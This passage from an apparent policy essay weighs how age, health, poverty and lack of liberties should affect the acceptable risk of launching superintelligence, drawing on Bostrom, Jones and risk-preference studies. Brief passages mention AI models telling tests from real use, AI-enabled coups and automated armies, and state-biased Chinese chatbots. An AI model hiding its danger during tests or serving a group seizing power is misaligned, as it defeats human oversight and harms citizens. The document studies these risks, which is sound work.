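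In Bostrom's timing model the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die while they wait. For someone in B the yearly chance of dying is about 2.9%. If the launch risk is 15% and falls by 22% a year, a year's wait cuts it by 3.3 percentage points, which is more than the danger of dying in the meantime, so it is better to wait. At a launch risk of 5% the same wait cuts it by only 1.1 points and is not worth it. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

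(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

where r is the yearly improvement in safety expressed as a continuous rate, about 0.248 for a fall of 22% a year. With 1,400 years to gain, people in B should want a launch once the risk is down to 10.1%, and people in A should hold out for 7.9%. The difference amounts to about eleven months. If the risk starts at 20%, B would wait 2.8 years and A 3.7.

These numbers are much lower than 97%. Launching at 50% risk may be better than never launching, but it would still be foolish if a few years of work would bring the risk down to 10%. If people stand to gain only 20 years, the best time to launch is even later, when the risk has fallen to 3.8% in B and 2.5% in A. If B's people have a one-in-four chance of access, they should wait until the risk falls to 1.3%, which takes almost three years longer than A's wait.

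Bostrom finds that the best delay before launch is usually under ten years. In his model, the best delay is short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Long delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If the risk is extreme and hardly falls, it is best never to launch.

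He also thinks that pausing for a few months once a system capable of superintelligence exists may reduce the risk more than pausing for a few years now, because researchers could then test the system directly and use its abilities in their safety work. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A company or government that follows it would also launch sooner if tests went well and later if they kept failing, instead of fixing the date in advance. This assumes that tests reveal the danger, which is uncertain if models can distinguish a test from real use.

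The timing model makes speed look more urgent than it is because it assumes a constant death rate. With 40 years left on average, that would mean 2.5% of people die every year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The actual share is lower because death rates are very low for most of life and climb steeply at the end. If 0.8% replaces 2.5% in the formula, the best moment for the world comes when the risk has fallen to just under 3%, instead of 8.9%. From a starting risk of 20%, that means waiting more than twice as long.

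The same correction can reverse the order of countries. When the gain is 1,400 years, anyone who dies during the wait loses roughly the same amount, whatever their age, so a population's loss from waiting depends on how many people die each year. About 13 in every 1,000 people die each year in Japan and about 7 in Kenya, because Japan has so many old people. On these figures, Japan's population should want a launch at a risk of 4.7%, while Kenya's should wait until the risk falls to 2.5%, even though Kenyans are in more danger than Japanese people of the same age. A more dangerous life still gives an individual a reason to want AI sooner, but not necessarily a country.

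### The old, the sick and the poor

According to Bostrom, the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people. Age makes the biggest difference in his timing model. With 1,400 years of life to gain and the risk falling by 22% a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch once the risk is down to 28%, while someone with 60 years left should wait over six years longer, until it is down to 6%. A grandmother and her granddaughter in the same house can therefore disagree about timing by far more than the average people of A and B do.

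A smaller share of people may die during a short delay in poor countries than in rich ones, as is the case in Kenya. This could be true even if Bostrom is right that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average despite being younger.

Bostrom then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more morally when the person who gets it is worse off. If the worse off gain most from speed, giving their interests extra weight should bring the best launch date forward. How much extra weight the old deserve depends on what makes somebody badly off. The old have a strong claim if it is having few years left, while the young do if it is having lived few years so far. Bostrom finds the second view implausible. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will each die at 30 without a drug, of which there is only one dose, and he sees no reason to favour the child.

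He prefers to consider the total length of a life. In rich countries that gives somewhat more weight to people in middle and old age, since the young can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. He leaves open what it implies for poor countries, where many children die in infancy. He also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about seventy and that later years add little. People may think so because old age now so often brings pain and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. If later years do add little, the best date moves considerably later, because the old would gain less from success while the young could still lose a normal lifespan.

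In the comparison between countries, giving extra weight to the poor changes the threshold only slightly. Suppose A and B have equal populations and one policy must cover both. With a gain of 20 years for everybody and equal weights, the joint threshold is 33.3%. If each year of life counts double in B, it rises to 34.3%. The change is small because the extra weight applies to what B's people could lose as well as to what they could gain.

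When access is unequal, giving extra weight to B's people lowers the joint threshold instead of raising it. If B's access probability is 25% and A's is 100%, the threshold is 23.8% with equal weights and 20.7% when B's people count double. On those numbers, concern for the worst off is a reason for more caution, so the prioritarian argument for speed holds only if the benefits reach poor people.

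It also depends on prioritarians judging ex ante, by how well off people are before the launch. A prioritarian who judges ex post would give most weight to whoever ends up worst off. That would be everyone if the launch failed, because all their lives would be cut short. The extra years from a successful launch would count for less, because people would be living longer than anyone before them. Judging ex post therefore lowers the threshold in every country, much as the declining value of extra years did.

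Even so, delay harms some people, and they may have no say in the decision. Bostrom worries that the people with influence over a launch might always be those who are neither very old nor very sick, and so can wait. By the time they are old, a younger group would have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait a little longer. He doubts these delays would continue while several companies compete, but thinks they would be more likely if a single company or an international body controlled the launch date.

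### Other ways to save lives

The formula compares superintelligence with leaving things as they are, but much of the danger in country B could be reduced without superintelligence. Children there die of malaria and diarrhoea, which doctors already know how to prevent and treat. Suppose better clinics and clean water would add five of the 20 years that AI would have added to the average life in B. People in B would then have 40 years left without AI and still 55 with it. Their threshold would fall from 36.4% to 27.3%, which is lower than A's.

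Someone who favors developing AI quickly can answer that these remedies have existed for decades and millions of people still lack them. That is a fair reply for a person deciding what is good for herself, because she has to consider the clinic she will actually have. It is a much weaker reply for a rich government that could pay for the clinic and chooses not to.

Less capable AI may also offer some of the gains at lower risk. A system that helps chemists design a malaria drug does not need to be better than humans at everything. Bostrom doubts that such systems would quickly reduce deaths worldwide, because clinical trials and distribution take years. But he accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from any source would make a longer wait worthwhile. He thinks a 50-year wait could make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, because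 most people alive now could then expect to live to the end of it.

### Children and future generations

Most people care about other people's years as well as their own. A parent in B with 35 years left might have two children with 60 years left each. If AI would add 20 years to each life and the parent values all three equally, the family has 155 years to lose and 60 to gain. The parent's threshold drops from 36.4% to 27.9%. For a parent in A with 45 years left and one child with 65, the threshold is 26.7%. The gap between the countries nearly disappears because families in B have more children.

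Bostrom replies that concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because old people may want a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want speed for the sake of their parents. That could happen in a country with as many grandparents as children, but it is less likely where children greatly outnumber the old.

Counting people not yet born makes a much bigger difference. Suppose that without a catastrophe humanity would go on for another 1,000 years with 8 billion people alive at a time, and that a successful launch would add 20 years to each life now in progress and change nothing later. The threshold is 33.3% if only people alive today count. It falls to 12.8% if a year of life for someone not yet born counts a tenth as much as a year for someone alive today, and to 2.0% if the two count equally. A longer future would lower it further. When future people are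 included, where somebody lives hardly matters, because most of the loss from a catastrophe is the lives of people not yet born, and that loss is the same for every region.

However, future people could also benefit from AI, and counting them may then justify more risk. The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones cited earlier on vulnerability) gives a simple example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). If AI permanently doubled human lifespans and the number of births stayed the same, someone who added up everyone's welfare without discounting the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for the longer lives.

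But that example again compares using AI with never using it. If people can have the longer lives fifty years later at a much lower risk, the delay harms those who die during the fifty years, but later generations lose almost nothing. A person-affecting view and a concern for future generations therefore conflict most sharply over how long to wait.

### Income and risk aversion

Charles Jones also asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for economic growth, where the gain is mainly income. In his first model, AI raises people's consumption by 10% for each year that society uses it, and each year of use brings a 1% chance of human extinction. He chose these numbers for illustration. In the model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is so valuable relative to consumption that the risk outweighs the growth. With his numbers, that happens when a year of life is worth ten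 times average yearly consumption. He estimates that people in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At 2 or more, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life, and rich people are already near it.

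With a coefficient of 1, society should use AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57%, at a total risk of about 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is about 2%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all with any of these coefficients. Small changes in the coefficient and the yearly risk, which nobody knows well, can therefore change the recommended policy from reckless to very cautious.

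Poor people are further from the ceiling on well-being, so Jones concludes that they would be more willing to gamble with their lives for a much higher living standard. By his formulas, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the average American should accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 7.1% for unlimited consumption. Someone with the same risk aversion who lives on half as much should accept up to 14.3%.

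The formula fails for the people it would have to cover in country B. With a coefficient of 2, it gives no positive value to a life on less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that such a person would lose nothing by dying. More than half of the world's people live on less than that, yet they look after their health and bring up children like everybody else. Economists fit the formula to what Americans will pay for safety, so it cannot be used to work out how much a farmer in Malawi values his life. This problem makes the precise thresholds unreliable, but it does not undermine the general point that extra income does more for a poor person.

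Better health raises the highest acceptable risk far more than higher income does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, that risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", since both are about staying alive, so the value of extra life is not limited in the way the value of extra consumption is.

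This makes access to medicine more important than access to growth. A country that got cheaper goods from AI but had to wait for the new treatments would have much less reason to accept the risk than one that got both at once.

### People who may die anyway

Economists have studied for decades how background risk affects what people will pay for safety. They measure willingness to pay with the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $500 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they pay $5 million in total and avoid one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million. Theory gives reasons to expect that people in constant danger would pay less than others to avoid a little more danger, and also reasons to expect that they would pay more.

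Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, describe a "dead-anyway" effect, which makes people in danger willing to pay more to reduce their risk of death. Money is of no use to someone who has died and has no heirs, so a person who will probably die soon gives up little by spending it on a better chance of survival. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 to a man if he lives and nothing if he dies. Its expected worth is 0.99 at a 1% risk of death and 0.80 at a 20% risk, so at the higher risk he should pay about 24% more for the same improvement in his chance of survival. By the same reasoning, he would demand more money to accept a small additional risk.

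This is compatible with Bostrom's argument because the two weigh different things. Bostrom compares years of life lost with years gained, and someone with fewer years left has less to lose, whereas Pratt and Zeckhauser's effect concerns money. A person in danger could therefore reasonably accept a high risk from AI for a cure but refuse a lower risk for a higher income. *Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* is consistent with this, since in its model a given gain in survival is worth more to people with worse prospects.

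Breyer and Felder (2005) show in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* that a wish to provide for a family can reverse the dead-anyway effect. Suppose a labourer supports three children and cannot buy life insurance. His wages will stop if he dies, so a dollar of savings may be worth 3 to his family then, compared with 1 while he is alive and earning. The expected worth of a dollar is 1.02 at a 1% risk of death and 1.40 at 20%. As the danger rises, he needs to save more for his children and can spend less on his own safety. In this example, he would pay 27% less for the same reduction in risk at 20% than at 1%.

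Insurance changes why people in more danger might pay more or less for safety, but it does not settle which they would do. Someone without heirs could put all their savings into an annuity, which pays only while the buyer lives. A fairly priced annuity pays survivors more when fewer buyers are likely to survive. People at higher risk would then be richer if they lived, and would pay more for safety because they could better afford it. People with heirs may pay more or less, depending on whether they buy annuities for themselves or life insurance for their families.

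The labourer's case is probably more common in country B than in country A, since fewer people in B have life insurance and most live on what they earn. Extinction complicates this case because it would also kill his children, and a father who spends little on his own safety might still give up a great deal to protect them.

Another effect, which economists call "why bother", lowers what people in danger will pay. A smoke alarm does less for a man who has a 50% chance of dying of cancer this year, because in half the cases where it saves him from a fire, the cancer kills him anyway. If he has no heirs, this exactly offsets the dead-anyway effect. The cancer halves both the benefit of the alarm and the expected worth of the money he would spend on it, so he should pay what he would have paid without cancer. If he has heirs, the money keeps some of its worth after his death, so he should pay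 less.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, also find that a higher background risk of death lowers what a person will pay for safety. More uncertainty about the person's finances has the same effect. Both findings hold under what they consider reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes to risk and to leaving money behind. Large background risks can have a substantial effect, but the effect of small ones is negligible.

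The yearly risks in countries A and B, about 2.2% and 2.9%, are small in this sense. For someone with no heirs or insurance, the dead-anyway effect would raise the price of safety in B by only about 0.7% relative to A. The effects might matter for a soldier at the front or a patient with advanced cancer, but they cannot justify treating the whole population of a poor country as either more or less willing to run risks.

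Studies of what people pay, or say they would pay, to reduce risk have not settled whether they pay more or less when their risk is already high. Breyer and Felder cite a survey in which most people offered more for a reduction in risk when their initial risk was low, the opposite of the dead-anyway effect. They also cite an analysis of a large panel that found no significant link between signs of higher risk, such as age or a recent hospital stay, and how much people valued an extra unit of money.

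## Do people with fewer liberties have less to lose?

People in countries B and C both have 35 years left on average, but people in C lack the liberties that people in B have. Bostrom also counts the "downtrodden" among those who should want superintelligence sooner. He doesn't develop the point for people who lack liberties, but his reasoning suggests an argument:

- A life without liberties is worse than an otherwise similar life with them.
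- Someone with a worse life gives up less by gambling with it.
- People in unfree states should therefore accept a larger risk from AI than people in free ones.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because the argument leaves out what people in C would gain.

### How much worse is an unfree life?

In January 2026 protests over the economy and the government spread across Iran. The authorities killed thousands of people and imprisoned about 50,000, including some who had only criticised them on social media, according to Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), the yearly survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House. People who risk death to change their government presumably think their lives could be much better under a different one. But protesters may not be typical, and some of those in Iran cared more about prices than votes.

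Suppose a year of life in C is worth 0.7 of a year with full liberties. A person who agreed with that figure would give up three of their next ten years to live the other seven in freedom. This assumed average can hide large differences between people. It would still be 0.7 if a year were worth 0.8 to four people in five, who lived quietly, and 0.3 to the fifth, perhaps a journalist or a member of a persecuted minority. Outsiders may also set the figure too low, as people did when they guessed how elderly hospital patients valued their remaining time.

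### What people in C could gain

Someone in B who faces a 1% chance of dying soon loses 0.35 years of free life on average. For someone in C, the average loss is equivalent to 0.245 years of free life, so in this sense people in C do have less to lose.

But they also have less to gain if AI leaves their government as it is. Suppose success adds 20 years to each life in both countries. If C stays as unfree as before, each extra year is also worth only 0.7, and C's risk threshold is 36.4%, the same as B's. A lack of liberties affects the threshold only if AI changes those liberties.

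| What successful AI does to liberties in C | Quality of life afterwards | C's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brings freedom | 1 | 55.5% |
| Changes nothing | 0.7 | 36.4% |
| Entrenches the regime | 0.5 | 10.9% |

If freedom and entrenchment are the only two possibilities, C's threshold is higher than B's only when the chance of freedom is above 40%. At a 20% chance, C's threshold is 25.8%.

Access to treatment matters here too. A government can put cameras in every street while only a quarter of its people get the new medicines. The population would then have an average of 40 years left at a quality of 0.5, equivalent to 20 free years. Without AI, they would have had the equivalent of 24.5, so AI would leave them worse off even if it carried no risk of catastrophe.

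A regime may also fall without any help from AI. If C would become free in ten years anyway, its people have the equivalent of about 32 free years ahead of them. An AI that brought freedom at once would give them a threshold of 41.8%. An AI that entrenched the regime would leave them with the equivalent of 27.5 free years, so no risk would be worth taking for it. The "less to lose" argument omits the fact that people under a dictatorship can lose the chance of outliving it.

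These differences look small when lives are very long. If success gives everyone 1,400 years of life, C's threshold is 98.3% with freedom and 96.5% without it. This assumes that life under the regime is still better than death. Someone who would rather die than spend centuries under its police gains nothing from the extra years.

### Surveillance and censorship

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. AI can do much of that work, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that it has drastically cut the cost and labour of mass surveillance. Democracies use AI too, and several American police departments have bought software that predicts crime.

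The strongest evidence that such tools help a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared government contracts for facial recognition with records of unrest since the early 2010s. Local unrest led officials to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The winning companies also developed more new products, including commercial ones, so repression and the AI industry strengthened each other. The study measures protest, though, and people who stop protesting may be just as unhappy as before.

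Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to research by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). This spending shows that the governments want AI surveillance, but not that the systems work.

AI is also changing censorship. In China, both the state and private companies censor, now with the help of powerful AI systems, as Law (2026) explains in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. The models themselves may keep information from people. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* compared how Chinese and foreign models responded to 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate when they did answer. The gap was smaller on less sensitive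 questions, which suggests that political pressure explains part of it, but the researchers do not claim to have proved this.

Using a foreign model does not fully solve the problem, because a government that controls what people publish in a language can influence a chatbot it doesn't own. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably when people ask in Chinese than when they ask in English. The researchers found Chinese state media text in training data, and when they trained an open model on more of this text, its answers became more favourable.

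Freedom has been declining for longer than these tools have existed. Radio Svoboda's *Україна названа «частково вільною» у звіті Freedom House* (2026) reports that 21% of people now live in countries Freedom House rates "free", compared with 46% two decades ago. Well over half of that fall comes from Freedom House's 2021 decision to move India from "free" to "partly free". Internet freedom has fallen for 16 years in a row, and in the latest year it got worse in 16 of the 38 countries Vesteinsson covers and better in eight. Many of the methods he describes are crude. Iran, for example, did not need AI to cut most of its people off from the internet for about 88 days.

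### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. In Bangladesh in August 2024, the army refused to enforce a curfew against protesters, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled. Bangladesh has since had the largest gains in internet freedom in Freedom House's survey two years in a row. But the interim government banned Hasina's party from the next election, and more than 280 journalists faced politicised charges in May 2026.

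*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could remove this dependence. A dictator with drones and robots that always follow orders could put down an uprising without asking anyone to shoot their neighbours. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two restraints on rulers that would weaken. Rulers avoid harming the groups their soldiers come from, because angry soldiers may overthrow them or stand aside while others do, and individual soldiers and officers can refuse a particular order.

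A historical argument points the same way. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, relates a standard account in which democracy spread after guns made large numbers of ordinary men more useful in war than a few armoured horsemen. If machines do the fighting, rulers may again need the public's support less. Hitler and Stalin also had mass armies, though, so needing many soldiers doesn't force a ruler to share power, even if it may make him more willing to.

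People in free countries could lose their liberties in the same way. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy by replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that group. If this happened in B and cut the quality of life to 0.5, the 55 years people had left would be worth 27.5 free years, fewer than the 35 they have without AI. Even a one-in-five chance of such a coup lowers B's threshold from 36.4% to 29.3%. The original argument is right that people who have liberties can lose them.

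A pause would not necessarily protect liberty either. Bostrom warns that governments might build a powerful control apparatus to enforce it, which could make the world more totalitarian. But a pause would also give existing dictatorships more time to fall before their rulers had automated armies.

### Why AI might fail to keep rulers in power

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt, mainly on statistical grounds, that AI can produce a perfect police state. If one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime and a system judges 99% of people correctly, then among a million people it would catch 99 of the 100 real opponents but also flag 9,999 innocent people. The police would anger thousands of loyal citizens if they acted on every alert, but they would miss more opponents if they made the system less sensitive.

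Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about 100 innocent people and 98 real opponents on the list. There may be too few human analysts to make that check, but AI could do some of their work. A second check would help much less if it used the same bad data as the first, and bad data is likely in a dictatorship because local officials adjust figures to please their superiors. People also learn to avoid detection by using coded language or leaving their phones at home.

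Iran shows the limits of current AI surveillance. The government installed AI cameras to identify women who broke the dress code, but women kept defying it, and the cameras did not prevent the protests of January 2026. The regime survived by killing people. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that rulers still need people to carry out repression, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

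The argument that autocrats still need people to make arrests and shoot is a good one when the technology is cameras and software, but robots that could do both would remove that need. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which machines autocrats will have. On present evidence, AI helps them find and discourage opponents but doesn't make them safe from an uprising or a mutiny. No country has yet tested whether automated forces would.

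*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because their AI agents may disobey them and automation will leave many citizens without work or loyalty to the regime. But agents that a dictatorship can't control may also endanger everyone else. Unemployed workers may have more reason to rebel, but they can no longer threaten to strike.

### Could AI help citizens and dissidents?

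Citizens can also use AI to translate banned reports, search leaked documents and get help writing a complaint when they have no lawyer. In a discussion with Rory Truex for *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to resemble social media, which some people used to organise and others used for repression, with results that depended on who used it better.

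The state usually controls the internet connection, which gives it a large advantage. During Iran's shutdown, companies began selling access to the global internet at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance. A dissident who relies on a foreign chatbot loses it when the government cuts the connection. A model that runs on a laptop would still work, but it would be weaker than the models the police can run in a data centre.

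Growth might also lead to freedom. South Korea and Taiwan became much richer under dictatorships and then turned into democracies. But South Korea's rulers gave way in 1987 after huge protests by people whose work the economy depended on. Wealth from automated factories would give workers less power to make demands. The 55.5% threshold depends on the assumption that freedom arrives together with the medicine, and the reasons to expect that are weaker than the reasons to fear entrenchment.

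### Preferences formed without freedom

Someone who has never had a liberty may not miss it. The philosopher Jon Elster called a preference adaptive when a person, without intending to, comes to want less because more is out of reach. His example was the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A monk who trains himself to want little is different, because he chose the change.

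The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people may learn to be content with very little, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how well they live. He cited a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty. He thought the widows had learned to expect less, rather than that they were healthier. Martha Nussbaum made a similar argument about women in India who saw nothing wrong with their treatment until they met other women and learned what they could claim. She also observed that people who gain basic liberties seldom want to give them up, which suggests that their earlier contentment came from not knowing the alternative.

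Adaptation changes what people want, but people also misstate their views out of fear. When citizens pretend to be loyal, Anastasopoulos and Lian call it "preference falsification", a term from the economist Timur Kuran. The next sections consider how much this distorts surveys.

Applied to AI risk, the theory can give a reason to expose deprived people to more danger, although Sen and Nussbaum wanted to show that such people are owed more than they ask for. Suppose a woman in C rates her life at 0.95 of a free one, and success would bring freedom. Her threshold is then 39.5%. If an outsider thinks she has adapted to her lack of freedom and lowers her figure to 0.7, her threshold rises to 55.5%.

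The correction has the opposite effect if AI entrenches the regime. If she expects entrenchment to lower her quality of life only slightly, to 0.9, her own threshold is 32.8%, while the outsider's figures of 0.7 and 0.5 give 10.9%. So an outsider can't use her adaptation as a general argument for taking more risk on her behalf.

Outsiders can also be wrong about what she values. She may know what an election is and still care more about her family, her religion or public order. People in free countries have adapted to their circumstances too. A sensible compromise is to treat her contentment as weak evidence that she doesn't need the liberty, but good evidence that she values being alive. Rich countries could refuse to sell surveillance tools to her government even if she has never complained, without concluding that her death would matter less.

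### Liberties as protection against risk

So far liberties have counted as part of what makes life good, but they also help people protect themselves. A free press lets people learn about a danger, free speech and the vote let them oppose it, and freedom of movement lets them leave. Courts let them stop it or claim compensation afterwards.

Someone without these protections can lose more from the same accident. In an invented example, an AI failure costs a household in each country $1,000. In B the household has a 60% chance of winning $800 in court, which reduces its average loss to $520. In C no court will hear the case, so the household loses the full $1,000. A company that never has to pay also has less reason to prevent the next failure. B's advantage shrinks if the developer is abroad and ignores B's courts.

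In 2022, customers in China's Henan province tried to travel to protest after a scandal at rural banks left them fearing for their deposits. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that local officials reportedly turned the customers' COVID-19 health codes red, which barred them from travelling. People who already had trouble getting their money back also lost the means to complain about it. The software was simple, and the harm came from officials who could misuse it without answering to the people they stopped.

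A court abroad can sometimes help. In 2019 Moscow's metro surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone, and in 2023 he won his case at the European Court of Human Rights. But Russia had already decided not to carry out the court's new judgments, so the ruling helped people more in countries that still obey the court.

A lack of liberties also makes it hard to know what risks people accept. When a worker who could quit stays in a dangerous job for higher pay, his choice is evidence of how much risk he will take for money. It isn't evidence of this if the state forbids him to leave. Similarly, a lack of protest against AI doesn't show that people accept the risk if they have heard nothing about the danger or would be imprisoned for protesting. Their government might accept the risk in their name, and a later section discusses whether such a government can speak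 for its people.

Compensation and emigration help only with regional harms. After human extinction there would be no courts and nowhere to go, so the liberties that matter for a shared catastrophe are those people can use beforehand to learn about the risk and object to it, and people in C also lack these.

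## Do people who face more danger accept more risk?

The prospect of a longer or freer life may give people a reason to accept a risk, but they may not act on it. Economists have studied how people facing different dangers treat risk, mostly by offering them gambles, testing them after disasters and wars, and estimating what they pay to lower their risk of death. None of this research concerns AI, and the results do not all agree.

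### Gambles around the world

The broadest comparison is *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. Interviewers asked each person to imagine choosing between a sure sum of money and an even chance of a larger prize or nothing. The researchers scaled the sums to typical incomes in each country. The next question raised the sure sum for people who had chosen the gamble and lowered it for those who hadn't. After five questions, the researchers knew roughly what the gamble was worth to each person. Their measure of willingness to take risks gave about equal weight to this result and to a question about how willing people were to take risks in general.

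People in sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.34 standard deviations above the world average on willingness to take risks, and people in Western Europe scored 0.11 below it. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. The ten most risk-tolerant countries were all in Africa or the Middle East. The gap between sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe is about two and a half times the average gap between men and women, but the two regions' scores overlap a great deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from sub-Saharan Africa would be more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen Western European about 62% of the time. Differences between countries account for 9% of the variation among individuals. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, but Falk and colleagues are confident that countries would account for no more than half even without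 that error.

Poverty does not explain this pattern well. Americans, Canadians and Australians were also more willing to take risks than the world average, while people in South and East Asia were slightly less willing. A country's average willingness to take risks was not significantly related to its income per person when the researchers compared the two alone. When they also accounted for patience, trust and willingness to punish unfairness, poorer countries appeared more risk-tolerant, but that result disappeared once they added controls such as climate and distance from the equator.

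An experiment with real money found a clearer link to income. *All over the map* (L'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) tested 2,939 students in 30 countries, using prizes of up to about €30, adjusted for local prices. Students in poorer countries were on average considerably more willing to gamble. This surprised the researchers, because other economists had assumed the opposite based on studies of rich and poor people within the same country.

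In a similar experiment, a representative sample of rural Ethiopians was about as risk-tolerant as the Ethiopian university students and more risk-tolerant than the Western students. This suggests that family wealth doesn't fully explain the Ethiopian students' risk tolerance, even though they might come from unusually wealthy families, which could make them bolder than other Ethiopians.

An average can hide differences between kinds of gamble. L'Haridon and Vieider found that students in poorer countries gave possible losses more weight relative to gains, which economists call loss aversion. These students also distinguished less sharply between likely and unlikely events, so they tended to treat a small chance as larger than it was. The table shows what the fitted equations predict for two male students, one in the United States and one in a country with the same level of inequality but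 a tenth of the income per person.

| Gamble | United States | Country with a tenth of the income |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of winning €20 | Worth €9.40 to him | Worth €10.10 |
| Even chance of losing €20 | Would pay €10.30 to avoid it | Would pay €9.20 |
| One-in-eight chance of losing €20 | Would pay €3.50 to avoid it | Would pay €4.00 |
| Even chance of winning €20 or losing some money | Accepts a loss of up to €11.30 | Accepts a loss of up to €10.70 |

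The student in the poorer country is bolder in the first two gambles and slightly more cautious in the last two. These differences are small, and the equations describe averages, so individual countries can differ from them. But the last two gambles are more like AI, which offers a possible gain and what many people believe is a fairly small chance of a very large loss. The general finding that people in poorer countries tolerate more risk may therefore not apply to AI risk.

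### Poor countries and poor people

Bouchouicha and Vieider (2019), in *Growth, Entrepreneurship, and Risk-Tolerance*, used answers from 107,000 people in 78 countries to the World Values Survey, which asked how closely they resembled someone who values adventure and risk for an exciting life. To test whether the answers reflect how people treat a gamble, the researchers also put the question to people in one district of India and offered them a 50% chance of winning 450 rupees. Each step up the six-point scale went with valuing the gamble about 8 rupees more, so the answers are related to financial risk-taking, but only weakly.

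People in richer countries were less risk-tolerant on average. The correlation between risk tolerance and income per person was −0.34, so income accounts for about 11% of the differences between country averages. Within countries, however, people with higher incomes were more risk-tolerant. Bouchouicha and Vieider call this the "risk-income paradox".

The two patterns can exist together. Suppose that in country A, poor people value a 50% chance of winning €20 at €8 and rich people value it at €9. In country B, the poor value it at €9.50 and the rich at €10.50. The rich accept more risk than the poor in both countries, yet people in B accept more risk than people in A. If poverty by itself made people take risks, the poor in each country would accept more risk than the rich.

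The economists Oded Galor and Stelios Michalopoulos offer one possible explanation, which is that risk-takers once had more surviving children. In poor farming societies, they could earn more and raise larger families, and their children tended to share their willingness to take risks. As countries grew richer and children became more expensive to raise, risk-takers were the first to have fewer children, so countries that grew rich earlier would have fewer risk-takers today. Bouchouicha and Vieider found some support for this. In most rich countries, risk-tolerant people have fewer children than others, while in poor countries the link is much weaker. But the data come from living people, so they cannot show what happened in earlier generations. If this explanation is right, people in poor countries may be more willing to take risks for reasons largely unrelated to the dangers they face now.

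Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti proposed that parents raise their children to suit the economy they expect them to live in. If starting a business pays well, parents have a reason to encourage boldness. They might also encourage it if life is risky anyway, because of disease, dangerous roads or insecure property. This second reason is closest to the claim that danger makes people accept risk. Bouchouicha and Vieider found only weak and inconsistent support for the theory, and measuring danger by death rates did not strengthen it. But they used deaths per 1,000 people, which also depends on the population's age. A better test would compare the chance of dying at the same age.

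L'Haridon and Vieider found that a well-known set of cultural scores, including one for individualism, explained almost none of the differences between countries in how much risk people accept. This is evidence against the idea that people in close-knit societies take more risks because relatives will help them if they lose.

The survey also contains some evidence that people in worse health, who are personally in more danger, are less risk-tolerant. The difference between people in very good and very poor health was about 0.27 standard deviations, after accounting for age, income and education. Falk and colleagues similarly found that old people were less willing to take risks than young people, in both rich and poor countries. If Bostrom is right, old and sick people have the most reason to gamble on AI, but they seem to be the least willing to take risks.

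The fact that people are already in danger does not show that they like taking risks. Someone with no wish for adventure may still agree to dangerous surgery.

### After disasters and wars

Countries differ in many ways besides danger, so comparing them can't isolate its effect on how much risk people accept. Disasters offer a better test, because an earthquake can hit one village and miss a similar one nearby.

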